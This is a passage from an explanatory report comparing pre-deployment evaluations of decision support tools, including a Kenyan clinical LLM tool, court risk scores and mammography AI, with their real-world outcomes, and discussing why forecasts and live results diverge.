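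## How well have pre-deployment results predicted real outcomes?

Clinics, courts, schools and child welfare agencies have used some decision support tools long enough for researchers to compare pre-deployment results with real outcomes, though a ministry may never learn whether a simulated crisis was realistic. The comparison is easiest to interpret when both studies evaluate the same tool in the same setting and measure the same outcome. Almost no published case meets all three conditions, so it is necessary to check what changed between the two studies in each case.

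### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, took part in two studies of a tool called AI Consult in 2025. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training. While an officer fills in a patient's record, AI Consult sends the entries to a language model and shows a coloured signal. Green means no concern, yellow means a moderate concern that the officer can choose to read, and red means a serious concern that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing. The officer can still reject the advice.

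*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits between January and April 2025 to clinicians with and without AI Consult, which Penda had randomly assigned to about half of its clinicians. Doctors who knew nothing about the tool read the notes from 5,666 of the visits and scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, with a 1 or 2 counted as an error. In March and April, the main period of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it.

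The researchers also calculated that the tool avoided one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits and one treatment error in every 13.9. Combining these figures with the percentages gives approximate error rates:

| | Visits with an error, without the tool | With the tool | Errors avoided per 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 55 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 72 |

Korom and colleagues forecast that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 of Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

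*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians who did not know which officers had the AI tool judged the events. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the other patients.

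| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | 22 April to 16 July 2025 |
| Clinics | 15 | 16 |
| Tool | AI Consult version 2, using GPT-4o | AI Consult version 2.0, using the May 2025 release of GPT-4o |
| Encouragement to use it | Coaching, personal feedback and recognition | No added incentives |
| Main measure | Errors that doctors found in the notes | Treatment failure |

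Agweyu and colleagues call the earlier tool "almost identical" to theirs. Both studies tested the tool live with real patients, so a difference between simulation and practice can't explain why one result was positive and the other was not. Most of the gap between the results comes from the difference between patients' health and a proxy for it, the quality of care as doctors judge it from notes.

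### Did the trial contradict the forecast?

The raw rates suggest that the tool was slightly harmful, but the trial's main analysis suggests a benefit. After adjusting for differences between officers and between clinics, the researchers estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This is equivalent to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the control group, while another supplied 2% and 13%. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw rates partly reflect differences between clinics. Neither the raw nor the adjusted difference is statistically significant.

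The trial could have detected only a large benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. If the tool reduced failures by 13%, as it did treatment errors, the odds ratio would be about 0.87, well inside the trial's confidence interval. Detecting a reduction that small would take roughly 130,000 patients, using the researchers' allowance for patients who share an officer. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives a similar figure, more than 100,000, for detecting modest effects on rare events such as hospitalisation.

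The trial makes a large benefit to patients unlikely, but it neither confirms nor rules out a small one. The 29,000 fewer treatment errors were not evidence that thousands of patients would recover sooner. The 2025 study had already found no significant difference in whether patients felt better. When Penda called patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those who had seen a clinician with AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of patients.

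The early study predicted the better ratings in the 2026 trial quite well. In that trial, physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with the tool.

This outcome seems to be only a rough measure of patients' health. If the doctors in the 2025 study were right, more than half of the visits without the tool included a treatment error, yet about 96% of the patients whom Penda reached said they felt better. Most of these errors cannot have mattered much within a week or so. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, notes in the University of Birmingham's announcement that many conditions in primary care get better with little or no treatment.

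The raters also saw only notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the 2025 study, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. In the trial, officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect fuller notes about the same care. When Agweyu and colleagues checked specific treatments, they found no clear gains. Among patients with a fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it. Officers started treatment for 17% of newly diagnosed cases of high blood pressure with the tool and 24% without it. The groups were small, and neither difference was significant.

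Patients' own reports are an imperfect standard. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of people whose prescriptions the raters judged inappropriate sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of people whose prescriptions were judged appropriate. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients who receive the medicine they wanted may be satisfied whether or not they needed it.

### The same tool, used differently

The main difference between the two studies is how much Penda encouraged its staff to use the tool, and this difference could have weakened the tool's effect in the trial. In February 2025, clinicians had training but no active coaching, and treatment errors fell by 4%, which was not significant. AI Consult also ran silently for clinicians without access, so the researchers could compare how often each group finished a visit with a red alert unresolved. Both groups started at 35% to 40%. Penda then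 chose enthusiastic users at each clinic to help their colleagues and told clinicians how they ranked in dealing with alerts. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

The 2026 trial had no coaching programme, because the researchers wanted to measure the tool under routine conditions. They reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. A hospital that buys the software without the coaching would probably get results closer to the trial's than to the 2025 study's.

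The control group may also have performed unusually well. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, in the same network and with about the same number of clinicians, so many officers in the control group had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult. Korom and colleagues found that users learned from the tool. The share of visits with at least one initial red response fell from 45% to 35%. If officers in the control group kept those habits after losing access, both groups would have benefited from the tool, making its effect look smaller.

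OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the 2025 study and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, but OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice. The doctors who rated the notes in both studies didn't know who had the tool, so the funding is unlikely to have affected the ratings themselves.

### Risk scores in court

Courts adopted risk scores mainly on evidence that the scores were accurate. But they hoped the scores would change judges' decisions, making them more uniform and reserving jail for the people most likely to offend (Stevenson and Doleac, 2018).

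In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score before deciding on bail. In the following months, the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, with a larger rise for people with low or moderate scores, according to The Intercept (2020). By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. Megan Stevenson, the law professor whose 2018 study produced these figures, told The Intercept that judges were returning to their old habits. An evaluation that stopped after a few months would have shown an effect at least twice as large as the one that remained in 2016.

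Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* also found that the number of people released before trial rose only slightly, and that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased. The rise in releases was presumably small because many of the people who no longer had to post bail would have paid it. The evidence is limited because the 2011 law also changed other parts of criminal justice and Kentucky replaced its risk score in 2013, but neither change can easily explain why an effect that began with the law then faded.

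In 1994 Virginia's legislature set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison to free space for violent ones. The state's sentencing commission built a risk score from the records of 1,500 past offenders, tried it in six court districts in the late 1990s, and introduced a revised version statewide in July 2002. The commission set the threshold so that the 25% of offenders with the lowest risk would fall below it. For these offenders, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, which the judge could reject.

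*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) makes two comparisons. One uses regression discontinuity to test whether the score influenced judges. It compares offenders just below the threshold with those just above it, two groups that should be nearly identical except for the recommendation. The score did influence judges. Offenders just below the threshold were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

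The researchers estimated the score's overall effect using difference-in-differences. They measured the change among eligible offenders from before to after July 2002, then subtracted the change among ineligible offenders over the same period. For example, if incarceration fell by five percentage points in both groups, the estimated effect would be zero. In Virginia, the estimated effect was very close to zero. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and these changes cancelled out. Fewer than half of the offenders recommended for diversion based on their scores avoided incarceration or received the shorter jail term that diversion allowed.

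Even with the same number of people in prison, crime could have fallen if judges were now imprisoning those more likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Part of the reason was that judges did not want to imprison young people, who have high scores because age strongly predicts crime. Young offenders' chance of incarceration rose by four percentage points relative to older offenders' when judges had the score, compared with 15 points in a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation.

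In the 2024 published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac report from a simulation that strictly following the tool's recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. An evaluation that assumed full compliance by judges would have predicted a drop in incarceration that never happened. However, the judges' departures from the recommendations were not necessarily mistakes, because judges may reasonably hold an 18-year-old less responsible than a 40-year-old for the same crime.

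Virginia also introduced a separate score for sex offenders, which allowed longer sentences for those at high risk and made no recommendation for the others. The average sentence still became shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from blame if someone they treated leniently offended again. They note that this would have been difficult to predict with policy simulations.

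When Stevenson and Doleac analysed Virginia's six pilot districts, they found much the same pattern as in the rest of the state, although the pilot used a meaningfully different score. This is one of the few signs that a small live trial can anticipate the results of a large one. But *Judging Risk* describes judges' use of the Virginia tool as "highly variable", which statewide averages hide. A pilot with a few enthusiastic judges could easily have given a different result.

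The randomised evidence comes from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges received scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool its developers had built from hundreds of thousands of past cases across the United States. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (*Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, 2023) found that providing the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on arrested people's later behaviour. This fits Ben-Michael and colleagues' later analysis of the same trial, described in the first section.

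These results don't directly refute the forecast that an algorithm could cut New York's pretrial crime by up to a quarter, because they involved different tools, places and decisions. Virginia's score was used in sentencing, where judges also weigh blame. But Stevenson and Doleac argue that judges' reluctance to imprison young people probably extends to bail. If so, some bail decisions that look like bad predictions in court records are deliberate, and better predictions would not change them.

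### Schools and child welfare

Wisconsin's dropout warning system performed as originally forecast. The state's developers had trained it on past students, and Perdomo and colleagues confirmed that it accurately sorted later students by their risk of leaving school. That result would have counted as a success in most early evaluations.

Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect on graduation with the same kind of threshold comparison as in Virginia. They compared students whose scores fell just on either side of the line between two risk categories, since schools saw a different label for each category. The warnings may have raised graduation by a few percent, but the data were also consistent with no effect. The tool and the setting were the same throughout, so in that respect the early evidence can be compared directly with the outcome. But the early evidence did not forecast how many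 more students would graduate or specify what a teacher would do differently for a student with a high score.

In child welfare, a risk-scoring tool produced better results in a live trial than its design would lead one to expect. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, where small teams of caseworkers discuss reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. The teams saw a risk score calculated from the family's administrative records for some reports and worked as usual on the rest. Children whose reports came with scores later had roughly 30% fewer hospital visits for injuries than the other children.

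Grimon and Mills found that teams using the tool were not more likely to investigate the children with the highest scores. Notes from the discussions suggest that the score covered the family's history, so the teams could concentrate on other details of the report. A simulation based on old records would probably have assumed that the tool works by sending caseworkers to the highest-scoring children. Because that mechanism was wrong, the simulation's forecast could have been right only by luck.

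This is encouraging evidence for decision support, because the trial was randomised and hospital records are a more objective measure than ratings of caseworkers' decisions. But the trial took place in only one county. Injuries that bring a child to hospital are rare, so a few cases can change the estimate considerably, and the true effect could be much smaller than 30%.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

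Mammography has the longest record of promising early results followed by disappointing later ones. In 1998 US regulators approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) software for breast X-rays. Radiologists first examined the images alone, then looked again at spots the software had marked as possible cancer.

In an influential early study, *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000) collected earlier mammograms of women whose cancer had been found at a later screening. A panel of radiologists decided that 115 of these cancers had been visible enough on the earlier images to justify calling the woman back. The software marked 89 of the 115, and the researchers concluded that it could prevent 77% of such misses.

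The 77% is an upper limit, like the 12 additional patients that the alert could catch at the invented hospital, because it assumes that the radiologist would act on every correct mark. In practice, each correct mark appears among a very large number of false ones, because only about five in every 1,000 women screened have cancer.

Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied screening mammography at 43 US centres, seven of which started using computer-aided detection (CAD) during the study (*Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography*). At those seven centres, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%, with no clear increase in the number of cancers found. Some researchers objected that radiologists needed more time to learn the software. Lehman and colleagues (2015) addressed this objection with later data on more than 600,000 mammograms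 (*Diagnostic accuracy of digital screening mammography with and without computer-aided detection*). Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without CAD, and sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without.

Neither study was randomised, and the centres used several versions of the software. But their results agree, and together they included far more women than the early tests. CAD had become routine in American screening by the time the second study appeared.

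### The laboratory effect

Many early tests of such software take place in reading sessions, where radiologists interpret old images and their decisions affect no patients. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) tested whether radiologists perform the same way in these sessions as in the clinic. Nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in a test session. Each radiologist had already read some of the images in the clinic, so the researchers could compare the radiologist's two decisions about the same woman.

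The radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = 0.035), and they also differed less from one another there. Gur and colleagues concluded that laboratory studies may misrepresent both how well radiologists perform and how much they vary. The laboratory test sets contained many more cancers than ordinary screening does, and missing one harmed no patient. The experiment does not show which of these differences, if either, affected the results.

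The study had no AI arm, but its result affects how to interpret tests that do. Suppose software helps a radiologist find a quarter of the cancers she would otherwise miss. If she misses 30 of 100 cancers in a test session, the software helps her find 7.5 more. If she misses only 20 of 100 in the clinic, it helps her find five more. The benefit falls by a third even though the software and her response to it are the same. Comparing her results with and without the software in the test session would therefore overstate the benefit to patients, even if the comparison is fair to both arms.

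### A success in Swedish screening

Newer software uses deep learning, which learns patterns from very large numbers of images instead of looking for features that programmers specify. In 2019 Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues tested one such product, Transpara, with 14 radiologists who each read 240 mammograms with and without it. The average AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.89. This gain was modest and came from a reading session, and past experience with CAD gave good reason to expect it to vanish in practice.

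The MASAI trial in Sweden then tested a later version of Transpara by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in much of Europe. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The software also marked suspicious areas on the screen.

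Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. With AI, they had 44% fewer readings to do, and false alarms hardly increased. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the higher detection rate does not prove a benefit. The more important measure is the number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings after a clear mammogram.

Kristina Lång's team published those results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial showed, as it was designed to, that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and radiologists had far less work. It did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, and it was not designed to measure deaths.

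The early reading session correctly predicted the direction of the result, but it tested a different use of the software. The 14 radiologists had the AI as a second opinion on every image. In Sweden, the AI also determined how many people read each image, which produced the saving in work. A reading session could not have predicted that saving without also modelling the screening programme.

### Early evidence and live results compared

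| Case | Early design | Forecast or hope | Live result | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult | Live study of rated notes | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | Care rated better again; no significant change in treatment failure | Nearly the same tool, same network, less coaching, different outcome |
| Kentucky bail | First months of use | 13 points more release without bail | Over half the increase gone by early 2016 | Same state; score replaced in 2013 |
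| Virginia sentencing | Past records, then a pilot | 25% of nonviolent offenders diverted | No net fall in incarceration, no clear fall in reoffending | Same state; score revised after the pilot |
| Dane County bail | Past cases from many places | Better bail decisions | Little overall change | Same score, new setting |
| Wisconsin schools | Past student records | Accurate warnings that help students graduate | Accurate warnings; small or no gain in graduation | Same tool and state, different outcome |
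| Larimer child welfare | Past records | Attention to children with high scores | Roughly 30% fewer hospital visits for injuries | Staff used the score in an unexpected way |
| Mammography CAD | Old images | Up to 77% of missed cancers caught | No clear gain in detection | Similar software, ordinary practice |
| Mammography AI | Reading session | AUROC up from 0.87 to 0.89 | More cancers found, 44% fewer readings, interval cancers not meaningfully worse | Later version, different workflow |

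Early studies predicted later results fairly well when both measured the same thing. Wisconsin's warnings stayed accurate, and raters preferred the notes of AI Consult's users in both the early and later studies. Most of the forecasts that failed depended on an extra assumption, such as that judges would keep following a score or that radiologists would act on the right marks. None of the eight cases includes a full prospective simulation with planted errors followed by a live trial of the same tool, so they provide almost no direct evidence on how well such simulations predict real outcomes.

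Eight cases are also too few to calculate how often early evidence misleads, and they are probably not typical. Researchers can compare early and live results only for tools that somebody put into use, which is a version of the selective labels problem. If a hospital tests ten alerts and drops the six that do worst, nobody learns whether the tests were right about those six. The four it keeps will tend to perform worse in use than in testing, because the best early scores are partly luck.

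Published results are also a biased sample. A company has little reason to publish a failure that no one else has noticed, which makes the record look too good. But a large study showing that a popular tool does not work is news, and researchers are more likely to investigate a tool that people already doubt, which can make the record look too bad. The organisations that allow randomised trials are also unusual. Penda already had electronic records, regular audits and feedback for its staff, and Agweyu and colleagues think these high standards may have left the tool less to improve. A clinic with weaker care might gain more from the same software, or it might lack the staff time to act on the alerts.

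## Why do simulated results and real outcomes come apart?

A forecast of a tool's benefit usually multiplies several estimates, so an error in any of them changes the result. The first mammography software put correct marks on radiologists' screens, but the radiologists using it did not clearly find more cancers. Judges in Kentucky gradually returned to their old habits. On the hypothetical ward, the latest forecast is that six more patients per 1,000 will be seen early. This does not predict the effect on their health, which also depends on whether the treatment works.

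### From advice to outcome

Researchers in health informatics call this sequence of steps an information value chain. As Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann (2026), in *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support*, describe it, clinicians use a system, get information from it, make a decision and act, and the action may then help the patient. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, a review of shared health records, adds that each step depends on the one before and that the chance of getting from one to the next varies with the setting. For the ward alert:

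harms avoided = patients the alert could help × share of alerts seen × share that change the decision × share of decisions carried out × share of patients who benefit

Suppose a doctor always comes when a nurse calls, and early treatment prevents serious harm in one patient out of three. Then:

12 × (90/135) × 0.75 × 1 × (1/3) = 2 harms avoided, per 1,000

The 75% comes from the simulation with nurses. If staff on the real ward act on only 50% of correct alerts, the benefit falls from 2 to about 1.3. Overestimating any of the four shares by the same percentage has the same effect, and several small overestimates compound. If all four shares turn out 20% lower than the hospital estimated, the benefit falls by 59%, to about 0.8.

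Clinicians can fail to take in an alert that appears on their screen. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described reading an alert the first time and later clicking through it automatically. Other alerts on the same screen can make this worse. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1.3 million reminders to 112 primary care clinicians in New York. For each additional reminder a clinician received per visit, the likelihood of accepting any of them was 30% lower. If the same ratio held on the ward, and nurses already received two other alerts per patient, a 75% acceptance rate in a simulation that showed only the new alert would fall to about 37% in practice. The study compared clinicians who may also have differed in other ways, but its result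 is a good reason to include the ward's existing alerts in the simulation.

Good advice may also not change the decision. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics. The tool's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of visits, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. Many of those notes may have needed no change. The evaluation also found harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final record. The hospital therefore needs to calculate a second product, using the shares for bad advice, and subtract it from the first.

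Sometimes staff believe the advice but cannot act on it. Vinnakota and colleagues imagine an intensive care patient who is recovering well from septic shock when software predicts that he will need a breathing tube within 48 hours. Staff already check his vital signs every hour, and he does not yet need more breathing support, so even a nearly perfect prediction would give them nothing useful to do. On the ward, the nurse can call a doctor, but if the doctor arrives in time for only 80% of calls, the number of harms avoided falls from 2 to 1.6.

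Staff can also make the right decision and carry it out badly, which a simulation doesn't measure if it ends when the nurse picks up the phone. For example, if an alert leads doctors to give a patient breathing support earlier, they still have to choose how much to give and when to reassess. Vinnakota and colleagues argue that these choices vary a great deal between clinicians.

### Which estimate should the hospital check?

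The hospital can set a plausible range for each estimate and calculate the result at both ends while holding the other estimates constant. In the ranges below, both ends for the 12 patients and the upper end for the 75% come from sampling error. The other limits are invented.

| Estimate | Value used | Plausible range | Harms avoided per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the alert could help, per 1,000 | 12 | 5 to 19 | 0.8 to 3.2 |
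| Alerts that staff see in time | 67% | 50% to 80% | 1.5 to 2.4 |
| Alerts on which nurses act | 75% | 50% to 83% | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Calls that a doctor answers in time | 100% | 80% to 100% | 1.6 to 2.0 |
| Early visits that prevent harm | 33% | 10% to 50% | 0.6 to 3.0 |

The effect of treatment is most worth measuring because its range is the widest relative to its size. Suppose the hospital will buy the alert only if it avoids at least one harm per 1,000 patients. Early treatment must then work for at least one patient in six. A larger simulation would give a more precise figure for the nurses but wouldn't show how often early treatment works. The hospital needs medical research on early treatment or, if there is none, a trial.

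The number of patients the alert could help is also uncertain enough to change the decision, but it is easy to check. Using 10,000 past records instead of 1,000 would narrow the range to about 10 to 14.

None of the other three estimates would change the decision on its own. *The medium, the message and the measure*, a review of telehealth, applies the decision-theory principle that information has no value if it changes nothing. The principle applies to the hospital's own tests as well as its alerts. But a wrong estimate of how often nurses act on alerts could still matter if another estimate is also wrong. If early treatment works for only one patient in five, the alert avoids 1.2 harms when nurses act on 75% of alerts and 0.8 when they act on 50%.

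### What the product leaves out

Multiplying averages is safe only if the links are unrelated. Suppose the 12 patients include six with obvious symptoms and six with subtle ones. Nurses act on every alert they see for the obvious cases and half of those for the subtle ones, which averages 75%. Early treatment helps one in six of the obvious cases, because their illness is already advanced, and half of the subtle ones, which averages one in three. The averages are the same as before, but the alert now avoids about 1.7 harms instead of 2:

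(90/135) × (6 × 1 × 1/6 + 6 × 0.5 × 1/2) ≈ 1.7

If treatment instead worked better for the obvious cases, the answer would be about 2.3. The hospital should therefore calculate the product separately for each kind of patient. It can reweight simulated results to match the ward's usual mix of patients, but that mix can change after deployment, for example during a flu epidemic or when a new surgical unit opens.

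People may also behave differently because someone is watching (often called the Hawthorne effect). Nurses in a simulation know that researchers are recording their decisions, and they probably expect something to go wrong. Both could make them act on more alerts than they would on an ordinary night shift. But the bias could also go the other way, since the radiologists in Gur and colleagues' experiment did better in the clinic than in the test session. After deployment, the hospital can use the alert's log to compare shifts with and without an observer.

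### Repeated use

Nurses may respond differently to their hundredth alert than to their first. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They define four effects, illustrated below with invented results from the sixth month of a trial.

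| Nurses' experience of the alert | Deteriorating patients for whom they call early |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 60% |
| See it for the first time this month | 72% |
| Have had it for all six months | 66% |
| Had it for five months, then lost it | 57% |

The immediate effect is 12 percentage points (72 − 60). The habituation effect, which comes from repeated use, is −6 (66 − 72). These add up to the global effect of 6 points (66 − 60), which is what the hospital would get from continued use. The skilling effect is −3 (57 − 60), so nurses who lose the alert do worse than if they had never had it. Wang and Baiocchi consider the evidence that AI erodes skills to be at an early stage. The skilling effect can also be positive, as it would be if Penda's clinicians kept the better habits they seemed to learn from AI Consult.

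A simulation that lasts one afternoon mostly measures the immediate effect. In this example, it would predict twice the benefit that the hospital gets by the sixth month.

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week emergency department trial of SHAKED, a tool that combines several large language models to advise doctors. The trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events, but doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

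Doctors also used the software less as a shift went on. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour at work (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor with a 68% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 36% chance four hours later.

Yesil attributes the drop in use to fatigue, but the department may also be busier or see different patients late in a shift. Doctors had about three times the odds of using the tool for radiology consultations, so they may have learned where it helped and stopped opening it elsewhere. In that case, the benefit would have fallen less than use did.

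If the share of ward alerts that staff see fell by the same proportion as SHAKED's use, the number of harms avoided would drop from 2 to about 0.9. That may be too pessimistic, because a doctor has to choose to open SHAKED while the ward alert appears by itself. Other studies show that use does not always decline. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no pattern of falling acceptance, although they cite another study in which doctors' response to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, a 30-day hospital pilot with 28 senior physicians, 18 used the tool daily and five gave up after first trying it. The hospital should therefore plan to measure use for months rather than assume it will collapse.

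### Earlier cases and later decisions

Habituation also creates a problem for trials that show a person advice in some cases and hide it in others. The standard analysis assumes that advice in one case does not affect the decision in another, which is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, prove that the assumption fails if a judge sometimes disagrees with a tool and her willingness to follow it depends on what she saw in earlier cases.

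They model this willingness in several ways. In one, a judge follows a tool more often as she gets used to seeing it:

chance of following = b + a × share of earlier cases with advice

In this model, a judge's chance of following the tool settles at b + a × s, where b is her chance of following it before she has any experience of it, a is how strongly experience changes that chance, and s is the share of cases in which she sees the score. Suppose b is 0.5 and a is 0.4, and the tool recommends cash bail for 20 percentage points more defendants than she would choose on her own. In a trial that shows her the score in a random half of cases, her chance of following it settles at 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.7, so the score raises the use of cash bail by 14 points (0.7 × 20). If the court then shows her the score in every case, the chance rises to 0.9 and the effect to 18 points. The trial's estimate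 is correct for a judge who sees half the scores, but 4 points too low for the court's plan to show her all of them.

A trial can also overestimate the effect of full use. In another of Raji and Liu's models, the judge has a limited capacity to respond to high-risk warnings and follows the tool less often as she sees more of them. With the same numbers, and with high-risk warnings in half of the scores, the trial would measure an effect of 8 points, but full use would produce only 6. In a third model, the judge loses trust as she sees the tool make mistakes. This model fits medicine better than bail, because a judge may not learn the outcome of one case before deciding the next.

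The Dane County bail trial used the design Raji and Liu criticise, with one judge who saw the risk score only in even-numbered cases. Imai and colleagues tested whether earlier cases had influenced later ones and found no sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that this test changes the order of the cases but not the share in which the judge sees a score. If the judge responds to the overall share, as in their models, the test would not detect the effect.

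Raji and Liu used the trial's data to simulate several judges with different shares of scored cases. The estimated effect on decisions changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulated judges followed rules the researchers wrote, so the results show how wrong a trial's estimate could be but don't show how the real judge behaved.

Trials can instead randomise by decision-maker, so that some judges always see the score and others never do. In Raji and Liu's models, this gives the effect of full use, and they call for further study of such designs. This requires more than one judge. Wang and Baiocchi propose a more elaborate version, in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and the rest gain or lose it at staggered times. That makes all four of their effects measurable, but it takes more people. When they simulated users who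 came to over-rely on a tool, this design needed at least 175 people to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising by case if past exposure mattered a lot, and about 3,700 if it mattered little.

Neither design works if the participants influence one another. For example, nurses talk about the alert, and a patient moved to intensive care because of it may take the last bed. Researchers then have to randomise whole wards or hospitals.

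### Limiting the risk

The table of ranges above is a sensitivity analysis that changes one assumption at a time. The hospital should also change them together. If the alert could help 12 patients, it avoids 0.2 harms per 1,000 when all four shares are at the bottom of their ranges and 4 when all are at the top. Both extremes are unlikely, so a modeller can draw random values from the ranges thousands of times and report how often fewer than one harm per 1,000 is avoided.

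A sensitivity analysis tests only the assumptions that someone thought to include. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, illustrate this with invented scores for a clinic that uses AI to read cancer scans. Based only on the results of diagnosis, the clinic scores 0.18 per case without the AI and 0.40 with it. They then subtract a penalty for blame each time a review finds that the AI led a doctor to miss a cancer she would have caught alone. With a penalty of 30 and some smaller adjustments, the score with AI falls to 0.15, so the clinic would do better not to use it. With a penalty of 15, the score would be 0.27 and the AI would be worthwhile again. Varying the AI's accuracy in an analysis that left out blame would not show why clinics might abandon a tool that helps patients.

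How people use the tool matters as much as the numbers in the simulation. In a larger model with 42 parameters, Lehner and Yeo let the AI decide the scans it was confident about, and the clinic was often worse off using it. When they changed only one rule, having a doctor read every scan the AI would have confidently cleared, both patients and the clinic benefited. The hospital should therefore vary the workflow in its simulation as well as the numbers.

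A model of staff behaviour should also be tested on staff who did not supply its data. Suppose nurses at one hospital acted on 75% of alerts in a simulation and 50% on the ward. A modeller might conclude that real rates are two thirds of simulated ones. If nurses at another hospital act on 60% of simulated alerts, the model predicts 40% on their ward. A real rate close to 40% would support the correction, while a rate of 55% would suggest that the gap at the first hospital had local causes. This test requires two hospitals that already use the alert, so it is not available to the alert's first buyer. A model that works at two hospitals with similar training and software may also fail at a third, or at the same two once staff have had the alert for longer.

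Finally, the hospital can publish its forecast before it switches the alert on. The forecast should give a range for each link and for the final result, and state when and how the hospital will measure them. Like setting pass marks before a simulation, this stops anyone from choosing a convenient measure afterwards. Forecasting each link also makes errors easier to find, because a change in the final result is very hard to detect. If 20 in every 1,000 patients come to serious harm without the alert, a trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group to detect a fall to 18, according to the sample-size formula given earlier. By contrast, 100 correct alerts are enough to distinguish a 75% response rate from a 50% one.

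A published forecast can still be wrong, and some of it may be impossible to check. Once the alert is running, nobody can identify the 12 patients whom staff would have missed without it, so a high response rate could come mostly from alerts about patients they would have noticed anyway. Similarly, a ministry can't observe what would have happened under the policies it rejects. A published target can also change behaviour. If nurses know the hospital expects them to act on 75% of alerts, some may call a doctor just to meet the figure.

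## In what order should the tests be run, and what do regulators ask for?

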